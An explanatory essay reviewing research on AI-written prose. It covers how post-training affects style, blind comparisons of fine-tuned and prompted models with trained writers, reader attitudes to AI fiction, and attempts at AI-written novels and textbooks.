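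The nine most capable models all used more rare word pairs and more of these odd subjects than people did in comparable text. The researchers also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the features became less common, so the models could have said much the same thing more simply. Translation tends to simplify any text, including a person's, but it made little difference to how often rare word pairs appeared in text from the Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3.

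Olmo gives the most useful comparison because its developers release the model at several stages of training. The version trained to follow instructions had a larger excess of rare word pairs than the base model. The excess was larger still in the version trained to reason, where it was about the same as in the leading commercial models. This supports Friedman's view that training for problem-solving can harm prose, and is further evidence that next-token prediction isn't the cause of the excess.

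Clark and colleagues think the cause may be pressure to pack information into fewer tokens. When the reward depends on a correct answer, nobody has to understand the wording. To test this, they trained a small Qwen model, which could already follow instructions, to turn lists of facts into English sentences, with a penalty for length. The model could always say the same thing in a shorter or longer way, for example by leaving out or keeping an optional "that".

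Without the length penalty or any penalty for drifting from the model's earlier probabilities, the share of short versions ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across training runs. With even the smallest length penalty, the model ended every run using the short version almost every time, whereas people vary their choice with the context. This preference extended to other phrases with an optional "that", such as "sure that", which this training had not covered. It extended much less to unrelated constructions, appearing in only one of the four tested. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but not that commercial developers caused the problem this way.

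This fault also differs from the blandness Lambert describes. Training on human preferences has tended to reward long answers that are easy to take in, while training on checkable answers may reward dense ones. A model trained both ways could be wordy in some places and cryptic in others, and people who call chatbots "robotic" might mean either fault.

Clark and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models from 2024 or early 2025, so they can't say whether today's models are worse than those. But their results are evidence that the decline is avoidable, because Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and eight of these differences were statistically significant.

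## Blind comparisons with human writers

In a blind comparison, people read a human text and a machine text without being told which is which, then say which is better. This tests whether people like the writing, while counts of pronouns and participles measure only how closely it resembles human prose. Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon ran the experiments that bear most directly on next-token prediction, because they tested the same chatbot with and without further training on an author's books. Trained writers clearly preferred their peers' work to the chatbot's when it was only prompted, but slightly preferred the chatbot's after it had been trained on the books.

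### Imitating fifty authors

The experiments produced two papers. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested a large group of general readers alongside the experts, while Chakrabarty and Dhillon studied the judges' reasons and interviewed the writers. Both papers used the same 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes. They had to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang or Cormac McCarthy.

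Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors and prepare a prompt for each. The prompt contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage, which the writer had to recreate in new words. For each author, three writers each wrote one excerpt, for $75 and with no time limit. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and paired each of the 150 human excerpts with a machine excerpt on the same content.

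The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which they paired with all three human versions.

Judges read each pair and chose the better-written excerpt. In a separate comparison, they saw the author's real passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three of the 28 writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and the general readers came from a group of 516 with college degrees. All judges had to explain their choices.

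### What the judges preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If judges choose the machine's excerpt 58 per cent of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, and the odds of choosing the human one are 0.42/0.58, or 0.72. Dividing 1.38 by 0.72 gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means judges preferred the human excerpt.

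Odds ratios can make a preference sound larger than it is. The experts' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text amounts to a nearly eightfold preference for human writing, yet it corresponds to choosing the human excerpt about 73 per cent of the time. The table gives each ratio with the matching share of choices that went to the machine:

| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
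| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The companion paper's figures for experts look more decisive. Experts preferred the human writer in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the model was prompted, and the machine in 62.2 per cent after fine-tuning. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted the majority verdict of the three experts on each pair, which tends to exaggerate a preference. If three judges each independently chose the human excerpt 73 per cent of the time, the majority would choose it 82 per cent of the time.

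The experts preferred the fine-tuned prose by a small margin. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of choices in its favour could be anywhere from about 52 to 63 per cent. They were much more certain that the machine had captured the author's style. Their agreement about quality rose from 0.41 for the prompted pairs to 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, so they largely agreed on which excerpts were better and weren't choosing at random between ones that seemed equally good.

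In one pair, a human writer and a fine-tuned model both imitate Marilynne Robinson. The human's excerpt opens with "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." The model's describes an absence "so full of longing it became a presence of its own". An expert and a lay judge both preferred the model's excerpt. The expert praised the rhythm of the sentence about absence, though its image may be familiar to readers who have seen a lot of chatbot fiction.

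All the fine-tuning results depend on 30 machine excerpts, and adding more judges wouldn't increase that number. With all readers pooled, most judgements of quality favored the machine excerpt for 28 of the 30 authors. But general readers supplied 21 of every 24 judgements, so this figure mostly reflects their taste.

### Why the experts changed their minds

Fine-tuning made the AI's prose much harder for software to identify. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. GPTZero, a rival detector, flagged 91 per cent of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

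Before the models were fine-tuned, experts tended to reject the excerpts that the detector Pangram scored as most machine-like. The odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for its style were 6.3 times as high at the lowest possible detector score as at the highest. General readers didn't penalise high-scoring excerpts.

Clichés partly explained the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. The researchers asked a Claude model to list the clichés in each excerpt, and counted only those that two of the researchers, checking independently, both accepted. The density of clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link under prompting, but after fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3 per cent, too small a share to distinguish from zero.

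Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference by removing such quirks. That is plausible, but the three stylistic features they measured together explained only about a quarter of the experts' dislike of machine-like excerpts from prompted models, so most of it must have had other causes.

Nobody told Chakrabarty's experts which excerpts were machine-written, but they may have recognised a chatbot's prose and marked it down for that reason. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers gave lower ratings to poems and stories when they believed a machine had written them. Justin Berg, a co-author, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced this penalty, including presenting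 the text as a collaboration. If the experts had the same bias, they may have preferred the fine-tuned excerpts partly because they didn't recognise them as machine-written.

The experts' written explanations suggest that they weren't judging only by whether a passage sounded like AI. Experts judging the same pair often objected to the same thing. For example, two of them complained that an imitation of Annie Ernaux explained too much, which is a fault whether a person or a model wrote it. But people can also find specific reasons for a dislike they already have, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better prose from the effect of sounding less like AI.

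### Two books or twenty-two

Across the 30 authors, the researchers found almost no relationship between the amount of text used in fine-tuning and how often readers preferred the machine's writing. They had two books by Tony Tulathimutte, for example, and 22 by Haruki Murakami. Fine-tuning a model and having it write 100,000 words cost a median of $81.

This may be partly because the researchers trained the models for Murakami, Atwood and two other prolific authors with one pass through the books, and the other 26 models with three. The extra passes narrowed the difference in total training, but not in the variety of text.

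Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o already had most of the necessary skill. Two books are too little text to teach a model to write English, but they may be enough to train it to use a particular style it has already learned. That would support Gwern's view that the underlying model can write better than a chatbot's prose suggests, and it would fit the evidence that post-training narrows a model's style.

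### What the experiment shows about prediction

To make the training examples, the researchers cut each author's books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had ordinary GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. The prompt in each example was to write an excerpt of a certain length about that content in the author's style, and the correct answer was the author's own passage. The researchers left out the real passages used in the test.

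Chakrabarty and colleagues call their training method supervised fine-tuning but don't name the loss. Supervised fine-tuning normally means next-token prediction on the example answers, and the procedure used no scores or rewards, so the objective was almost certainly the one used to train base models. The model also wrote at a temperature of 1, so the quality of its prose didn't depend on an unusually cautious setting.

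Further next-token training made a chatbot's prose less clichéd and trained writers more likely to choose it. This is strong evidence against the claim that such training can only lead to the most familiar phrasing.

GPT-4o's earlier post-training still played a part. It had taught the model to follow instructions, which probably helped it cover the required content. The researchers also ran the fine-tuned model's excerpts through ordinary GPT-4o, which they told to fix grammatical errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies. In a few cases, they regenerated an excerpt because the model had left something out or copied the author's words. The judges therefore never saw the fine-tuned model's raw output, and some of the coherence they rewarded may have come from ordinary GPT-4o's post-trained ability to edit.

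The prompts also followed the original passage in order, so the model never had to decide what should happen or what to leave out, which is much of an author's work. The descriptions in the prompts sometimes seem to have supplied the wording too. A passage by Colson Whitehead says that America's foundations are "murder, theft, and cruelty", and both the fine-tuned model and one of the human writers used those three nouns in that order.

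The human writers had the same help, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but they weren't writing in their own voices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that skilled writers may not be especially good at mimicry and may not do their best work for a fee. Many writers also refused to take part because the researchers worked on AI. The researchers couldn't use the famous authors' own passages as the human samples, because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

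So the fine-tuned model reached the level of talented young writers imitating another author for a page. This doesn't show whether it could match Robinson or Whitehead at their own work.

### Stories and poems for general readers

General readers preferred the chatbot's excerpts even without fine-tuning, and other researchers have found the same with complete short stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026. The study had 1,682 participants, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). In the main experiment, each participant read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told some participants that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of the true author.

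Readers found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. ChatGPT's stories with a human label got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Appel, Malecki and colleagues describe earlier research in which readers were less absorbed in contemporary stories labelled as AI-written than in the same stories labelled as human, though the effect was smaller for science fiction.

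In two further experiments, which had 905 participants in the preprint, people read both kinds of story and did no better than chance at guessing who had written each. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This fits Russell and colleagues' finding that daily chatbot users are very good at spotting machine text.

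The study has had a lot of press coverage, and the new research in Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), broadcast on 2 December, is the same paper. The study's main weakness is its small number of stories. With well over a thousand readers, Sears and Weisberg could measure opinions of these six stories precisely, but three stories are a very small sample of what people write. If one of them happened to be dull, recruiting more readers would not have made the sample more representative.

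Larger and less formal tests have mostly favoured AI writing, though sometimes only slightly. More than 86,000 people took the New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on a blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and preferred the AI stories. People choose to take such quizzes, so they may not be typical readers.

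An earlier study of poetry found something similar. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that non-expert readers did slightly worse than chance at telling ChatGPT's imitations of famous poets from the poets' own work, and rated the imitations more highly. They suggested that readers liked the imitations more because they were easier to understand. The model is now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as a sign of how early lay readers began to prefer machine-written work.

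### Ratings and behaviour

People give up nothing when they rate a story in an experiment, so Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people how much money or work they would give to finish reading a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, as in the other experiments, but it didn't change how long they read or how much they would pay or do to finish. Some of the penalty for AI authorship may therefore reflect what people think they ought to say.

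Sales figures, however, seem to favor human writing. Holloway mentions in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* that Chakrabarty analyzed more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that those with signs of AI writing sold less well than the others. This doesn't necessarily mean that buyers disliked the prose, since people who use AI to produce a book quickly may also spend less on editing and marketing it.

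### Why experts and general readers disagree

In Chakrabarty's experiments, every judge had to choose which excerpt was better written, considering how well the ideas flowed, how natural and smooth the writing was, and how well it achieved its goals. General readers mostly judged by flow and smoothness, while experts gave more weight to the writing's goals.

One lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so the judge was objecting to a feature of his style that the writer had reproduced correctly. In another pair, about a character called Kant, an expert liked the second excerpt for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice" and its internet slang, which suited a character who spends his life online. A lay judge preferred the first excerpt because the second was hard to follow and needed rereading.

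Neither judge of the Kant pair was wrong. The lay judge found a real lack of clarity, if a clear passage is one that readers can restate after a single reading. The expert noticed that the difficulty conveyed something about Kant. A chatbot trained to please people in a hurry will tend to do well with lay judges. Of the three prompted models, GPT-4o did best with lay judges, but the experts' majority verdict favoured it over the human writer only 12 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the experts.

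General readers' judgments therefore show that chatbots can write a page or a short story that is easy and pleasant to read. These readers barely agreed with one another, so their judgments don't establish that chatbots satisfy a single popular taste.

The experts come closer to testing whether a writer's choices serve a purpose, because they ask what an image or viewpoint contributes to the passage. But they may agree partly because they had similar schooling. One of the writers told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that students arrive at these programmes having read "all the same books". Another saw no difference between the homogenising effects of AI and of the programmes. A panel of crime novelists or newspaper editors might agree just as strongly but choose different excerpts.

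The experts' low opinion of prompted prose was also based on models from 2024. Today's models are much more capable overall, but Clark and colleagues' work on rare word pairs and odd subjects gives some reason to doubt that their prose has improved as much. Repeating the experiment with current models might or might not give the same result.

### The writers' reactions

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. They first sent each writer 15 pairs of excerpts in which a judge had preferred the machine's to the human's. In ten of the pairs, the losing excerpt was the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had been the judge.

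Several interviewees were shaken. One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI writing. Another went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third said the AI was a competent writer, at least line by line, and was surprised that it understood irony. They saw only pairs that the AI had won, so the interviews probably overstate its success.

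Looking back, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier excerpt over the more unusual one. Experts who compare short passages out of context may sometimes judge as general readers do. If so, some of their votes for the fine-tuned model reflect its smooth prose rather than the literary qualities they say they value.

Other writers responded by changing their account of what writing is for. One described it as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a person loses by handing the work to a machine. Another said that people buy a book expecting to find another mind behind it. On this view, a machine's novel would lack something even if it matched a person's word for word. That may be a good reason to prefer human books, but a blind test can't measure what is missing, and the view doesn't predict how well a machine's sentences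 will read.

### Writing with a practical purpose

For some kinds of writing, such as charity appeals, results matter more than taste. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

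Persuasion suits a chatbot because someone else has already decided what the text should achieve, so the chatbot, like a ghostwriter, doesn't need to care about the subject. The result doesn't show how much next-token prediction contributed, because a system that reliably follows requests to persuade has normally had post-training. Donations also don't show that the prose was good, since a blunt list of facts can raise more money than a beautiful essay.

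## Attempts at book-length writing

A novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long as the longest excerpts in Chakrabarty's experiments. A model could win every comparison of such excerpts and still be unable to write a book, because much of what makes a novel good depends on how distant pages connect. There is less evidence on whole books than on excerpts. It suggests that models can write a book's length of readable prose once they have a plan, but don't yet follow the plan reliably to the end.

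### Surprise and inevitability

In *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (2026), Katherine Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, argues that long fiction is hard for a model to write in one pass, from the first word to the last without going back. She starts from the apparent paradox that developers have taken legal risks to train on modern books, including novels, yet their models still struggle to write a compelling novel.

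Part of the difficulty is plot. Elkins says that events in a good novel surprise readers when they happen but seem inevitable in retrospect. In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet finds Mr Darcy arrogant, and he calls her "tolerable; but not handsome enough to tempt me". Darcy's letter later shows Elizabeth that she has misjudged him. It comes as a shock, but Austen had already planted clues, such as the evasiveness of Mr Wickham, Darcy's accuser. Readers of a romance usually know that the couple will end up together, but they can't imagine at the start how it will happen.

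A plot twist that surprises readers but makes sense on rereading is hard to arrange, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader gives a rude suitor a 10 per cent chance of turning out to be decent, and the author plants three independent clues, each twice as likely to appear if he is decent. A reader who weighed all three would raise the chance to 47 per cent, while one who overlooked them would stay at 10 per cent until the truth came out and notice them only on rereading. The author has to judge how much readers will overlook. A good next-token predictor resembles the reader who weighs every clue, so to write such a plot it must also learn what ordinary readers miss. It could learn this from how novelists place their clues, although novels don't label them.

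Later events can also change what an earlier detail means. A dinner guest mentioned in passing becomes the most important person in the scene once the reader learns that he is the murderer. Prominence is a useful guide to importance in most non-fiction, because writers repeat or emphasise what matters, but novelists often hide important details. A model writing in one pass also can't go back and revise the dinner scene after deciding who the murderer is.

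The remaining difficulty Elkins identifies is emotion, which a novelist has to arrange at several scales at once, from single words to the whole book. Elkins and a colleague, Jon Chun, have traced the emotional shape of hundreds of novels by scoring how positive or negative the language is and smoothing the scores into a curve. A climax depends partly on the tone of the prose long before it. A reviewer of *Death of an Author*, Stephen Marche's 2023 AI-assisted novella, noticed an "eerie placidity" even when alarming things were happening. Elkins also cites a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues, in which machine-written stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones. Performance improved by more than 40 per cent when the researchers explicitly built features such as turning points into the generation process.

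### Limits of the model and limits of the prompt

The chain rule means that an exact next-token predictor would have none of these difficulties. Elkins is writing about real models, and calls one-pass writing a practical obstacle. People can sometimes overcome it. Charles Dickens published his novels in instalments and couldn't revise chapters that readers had already bought, though he kept notes on what was to come. Elkins accepts that models can plan a line of verse, but a chapter is far longer.

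Much of the evidence Elkins cites that models are weak over long texts is about reading. In a 2024 test called NoCha, models judged claims about novels correctly 59.8 per cent of the time when a single sentence was enough to check the claim, and 41.6 per cent of the time when they had to reason across the whole book. Elkins acknowledges that this doesn't measure plotting, and models have improved at many tasks since then.

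Elkins also warns that reported failures may reflect how people prompt and configure the models. For example, Rettberg and Wigers collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o mini and found that they shared almost the same plot, in which the hero lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. But all the stories came from one small chatbot and one prompt. Elkins and Chun had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors, and the models produced distinctive voices and surprising jokes, though never a coherent long work. Elkins suggests that safety training, instruction tuning or the standard chat interface may have made later models' writing more conventional. These explanations are hypotheses, because the early and recent experiments differ in almost every respect.

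Elkins's laboratory is now studying complete AI-generated novels. Its preliminary finding is that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how researchers access it, what prompts they use and what steps they take it through. Elkins sees no reason to think the present limits are permanent.

### Training on plans and whole novels

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of next-token training on books. The researchers work for Pageshift Entertainment, which makes models for writing fiction, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their dataset and model, which lets others check the work.

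One project aimed to teach a model to plan a book before writing it. It made a plan for each of about 6,000 public-domain books by summarising the book with two versions of the language model Qwen3. It divided each chapter into scenes, scored each scene on seven qualities such as action, dialogue and pacing, and listed the scene's events in short bullet points. It then combined the scene summaries into chapter summaries, and those into a description of the whole book that covered its story arcs, its characters, the rules of its world and about 35 points of style. For *Pride and Prejudice*, a scene summary might record that Darcy refuses to dance with Elizabeth, and a story arc might say that her dislike of him turns into love. The last step was to write a blurb and an imaginary request from a user who wants such a book. Some requests contained deliberate spelling mistakes to make them more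 realistic.

Training reverses the order. Each example begins with the request, followed by the blurb, the plan of the book, the plan and original text of the first chapter, and then the plans and text of the later chapters. The model learns to predict every token after the request, using the ordinary log loss, so it learns to write the plans as well as the prose. Plans make up 39 per cent of the training tokens and the books themselves 60 per cent. The average example is about 107,000 tokens long.

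Zierstek and colleagues started from Ministral 3 14B Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from the French company Mistral. Developers train assistants to be honest and direct and to clear up confusion, but a novelist needs to write liars and unreliable narrators and to keep secrets for 200 pages. Starting from a base model should have left less of the assistant's behaviour to undo.

The base model showed more signs of instruction training than the researchers expected. After training on only plans and novels, it still got about half the questions right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the researchers phrased them as instructions. In historical fiction, it sometimes brought in real historical figures who added nothing to the story. The researchers suspect that Mistral included instruction-like text in a late stage of the base model's training. They infer this from the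 model's behaviour, but a base model can also pick up some arithmetic from ordinary web pages. For their next version, they plan to use an older base model or train their own.

The experiment also departs from pure prediction because the researchers continued training until the model's output had low entropy, which earlier work had found makes long text more stable. This made the model a somewhat less accurate predictor in exchange for steadier prose, as with the instruction-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested.

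### Scoring the first chapters

The researchers wrote 360 requests for books (240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction), with some help from another language model. They compared their model's first chapters with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models, which anyone can download. No human readers judged the chapters. The researchers also chose not to ask a language model which text was better, the usual practice, because they think such models can't reliably tell good writing from bad.

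The model Gemma 4 31B extracted facts from each chapter, such as who wants what and which questions remain open. Fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. Most of the tests look only at the first 12 paragraphs. To pass the test for a continuing goal, for example, a chapter must show a character with a goal who meets an obstacle or makes an attempt in the first four paragraphs, and must show someone still acting on that goal in paragraphs 5 to 12.

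| Test | Pageshift's model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% |
| Same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| Blocked goal leads to a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| Initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
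| Viewpoint is under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Background arrives when needed | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% |

Pageshift's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. The paper's claim that a small specialised model outperforms the leading general ones is based on these results. But against the open-weight models, it came first on only three tests, and its lead of 1.6 points on background information is within sampling error for 360 prompts. It averaged 51 per cent over the seven tests, compared with 49 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34 for GPT-5.5.

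The clearest result is for unresolved mysteries, where Pageshift's model scored twice as high as any other. Zierstek and colleagues think assistants do badly here because they learn to answer questions rather than leave them open. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's model is also an assistant, and it nearly matched Pageshift's overall. The comparison doesn't include the original Ministral base model or a version trained on the same novels without plans, so it can't show whether the plans, the novels or the choice of a base model caused the difference in scores.

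It doesn't include any human novels either, so we can't tell what score a good first chapter should get. A chapter that introduces its heroine's goal in the sixth paragraph fails the goal test, however well written it is. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by models, and found that none was a reliable substitute for human judgement. Zierstek and colleagues' rules were not among the methods it tested, but the result shows why they need checking against readers' judgements. For now, their scores are evidence about certain habits of storytelling and only weak evidence of how good the prose is.

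### Losing the plan

The paper's results on consistency are more informative about whole books. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how well each stage of the output followed the one before, then converted the ratings to percentages, so that a 4 became 50 per cent. For original fiction, the blurb scored 94 per cent for following the user's request, the book plan scored 54 per cent for following the blurb, and the first chapter scored only 39 per cent for following the book plan. The last two scores were even lower for fan fiction, at 28 and 31 per cent.

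Each chapter also has its own, more detailed plan. The first chapter scored 73 per cent for following its plan, the second 65 per cent and the last one evaluated 51 per cent. Zierstek and colleagues say this isn't good enough for reliable book-length writing. If the text runs long enough, the model starts repeating itself and never recovers, so it can't consistently finish a book of the full length it was trained on.

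The plan was still available to the model throughout. While the model wrote a chapter, on average about half its attention went to earlier material, including the plan, and the rest went to the chapter so far. Attention shows where a model gets information, but not whether it follows the plan.

Error accumulation could explain the decline. The model was trained only on chapters that matched their plans, because the plans were summaries of those chapters. When it writes, a chapter that strays from its plan becomes part of the input for the next one. The low entropy might also contribute to the endless repetition, as it did when GPT-2 always chose the most likely word. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

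### Complete novels and how to judge them

Few researchers have had people evaluate anything close to a complete AI-written novel, partly because it takes so long. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) generated books averaging 49,000 words from outlines. Readers rated five passages from each book and then answered questions about the whole book. Agreement between readers was only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attributed this to how subjective the task was and how hard it was to follow such long stories.

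*From Personas to Plot* (2026) compared ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages, and used language models as judges. People then read samples of the judges' comments and decided whether the text supported them. That is a weaker check than asking readers for their own opinion first, because the text can support a comment that still misses what is wrong with the story.

Some systems try to improve consistency by keeping notes on the characters and the world. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people scored 15 long stories out of 100. Stories from NarraWorld, which keeps such notes, averaged 84.5, and stories from a model given only the full text averaged 80.1. Surprisingly, the model with the full text scored higher on the coherence of its world, 88 to 86, while NarraWorld scored higher on character, plot and style. Readers' scores for style differed from one another by an average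 of 9 points, and each method wrote only five stories, so a 4-point lead is weak evidence that NarraWorld writes better stories.

### Published novels

The best-documented commercial case is Coral Hart, a South African romance writer who works under a pseudonym. She described her process to the news agency AFP in *370 books in 20 months* (The Straits Times, 2026). Hart decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and AI then drafts the whole book in one sequence. The first draft is generally not good, so AI goes over it once for structure and again for continuity errors, such as dropped plot threads and changes in a character's eye colour. A human proofreader then removes signs of machine writing and rewrites some of the text.

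Hart had spent 14 years in publishing and written several dozen books before using AI. She says that if you just ask ChatGPT or Claude for a book, you get "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". But her operation finished 370 books in 20 months, about one every 40 hours, so the human planning for each can't take very long. Romances also follow familiar conventions, which supply part of the plan.

Hart estimates that she has sold more than a million books, or about 2,700 copies per title. She has an interest in making her method look successful, because she teaches it to other authors and is about to launch software for them. According to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), Amazon's subscription service pays her by the number of pages people read. If so, at least some people are reading far into the books. That is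 better evidence than sales alone that the books are coherent enough for their audience, though it doesn't show that they are good by other standards.

Many others besides Hart publish books containing AI text. For the study of self-published titles mentioned earlier, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty and other researchers ran an AI detector on the full text of each book. They estimate that about a fifth of recent self-published books contain at least 25 per cent AI text, according to the Guardian. Books with signs of AI writing sold less on average, but some took top places in the sales rankings from books with no detected AI text, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes, and none disclosed the use of AI. A detector can't show who planned a book or how many drafts it went through, so we can't tell from these figures what the models did alone.

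The same problem arises with literary fiction. In October 2026 a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thelyson Orelien lost its place on the shortlist for France's Goncourt prize after accusations that he had used AI, which his publisher confirmed. According to Hart, critics had praised the book before the controversy. But using AI could mean anything from polishing sentences to generating chapters, so we can't judge a model's ability from the praise without knowing which parts it wrote.

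### Textbooks and shorter non-fiction

Non-fiction should be easier in some ways, since the facts supply much of the content and it doesn't need a surprise ending. Nathan Lambert expected models to catch up with human authors here. In *I wrote an AI textbook* (Interconnects, August 2026), he described finishing a textbook on training models with human feedback. Models wrote well under 1 per cent of the book's text, and he estimates that they can save an author 10 to 20 per cent of the effort.

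The models were excellent at small tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro found subtle errors throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude made useful suggestions when Lambert was stuck. When he asked for a whole chapter, the result had confusing wording in places, muddled organisation and random conceptual errors. He thinks the errors compound as a model adds one piece to another. In code and mathematics, training with automatic checks has greatly reduced such errors, but no automatic check can determine whether a chapter explains its subject in the right order.

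This is one expert's experience in his own field, and he set a high standard for the book. Lambert also points out that most people give a model one short request and accept the first answer. When he asked Claude Fable 5 how it had written a poem, it replied that it had made a minimal plan and then written straight through. A model's account of its own workings isn't reliable. Lambert thinks the results would improve with heavier prompting, more work by the model before it answers, and the opinions of other models. He doesn't expect these methods to transform the results, and he thinks people will still do most of the work on the best textbooks two to five years from now.

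*HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a broader range of writing, with 1,302 tasks in Chinese at three levels of guidance. The models had to fill a gap in an existing text, expand an outline, or write from a one-sentence summary. The average score over all ten models fell only slightly, from 5.55 out of 10 for filling gaps to 5.51 with an outline and 5.29 with only a summary. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, did about equally well at every level. Feng and colleagues describe a clear gradient of difficulty, but GPT-4o, whose score fell from 6.60 to 5.61 to 5.36, is an extreme case.

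Fiction was among the weaker kinds of writing, averaging 5.07 compared with 6.02 for letters, though plans and regulations scored slightly lower. When the models worked from outlines, longer instructions were associated with lower scores. Longer outlines may belong to more difficult pieces, so this doesn't show that detailed outlines make the writing worse.

While preparing the tasks, Feng and colleagues also had experts choose the best of four versions of each text, one by a person and three by models. The experts chose the human version almost 90 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had already discarded the weaker human texts, and the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, had no chance to revise. The results show how well models write with less guidance, but the pieces averaged under 2,000 Chinese characters, which is too short to show how well models write at length.

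### Outlining and revising with the same predictor

Hart and Pageshift both use plans, and Hart's system also revises. Human novelists make outlines and rewrite chapters too, and hardly any can produce a finished novel in a single draft, so it would be odd to require that of a machine. A critic could say that the extra steps concede Elkins's argument, since a model that could write a novel wouldn't need them, but this would impose the same requirement.

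Outlining and revision don't require a different kind of model. An outline is text, so a next-token predictor can write one and then predict the prose that follows from it. It can also read a draft and write a new version after it. A system that writes one token at a time can therefore plan a book and revise earlier choices. Elkins objects to one-pass generation and thinks outlines and revision may well be part of the solution.

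However, Pageshift had to add plans that the published books lacked, and it used another company's post-trained models to write them. These plans also differ from the ones novelists use. A summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, leaves out the versions Austen rejected. A model trained on such summaries learns what the plan of a finished book looks like, but not how to choose between plans. It may therefore commit to a weak plot in the outline, as it would have in the prose, although an outline is much quicker to replace than a novel.

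When a model chooses among its own outlines, the gain depends on how well it can tell the excellent ones from the rest. Suppose 10 per cent of the outlines are excellent. If the model approves 80 per cent of the excellent outlines and 20 per cent of the others, 31 per cent of the approved outlines will be excellent. If it approves 60 per cent of the excellent outlines and 40 per cent of the others, only 14 per cent will be.

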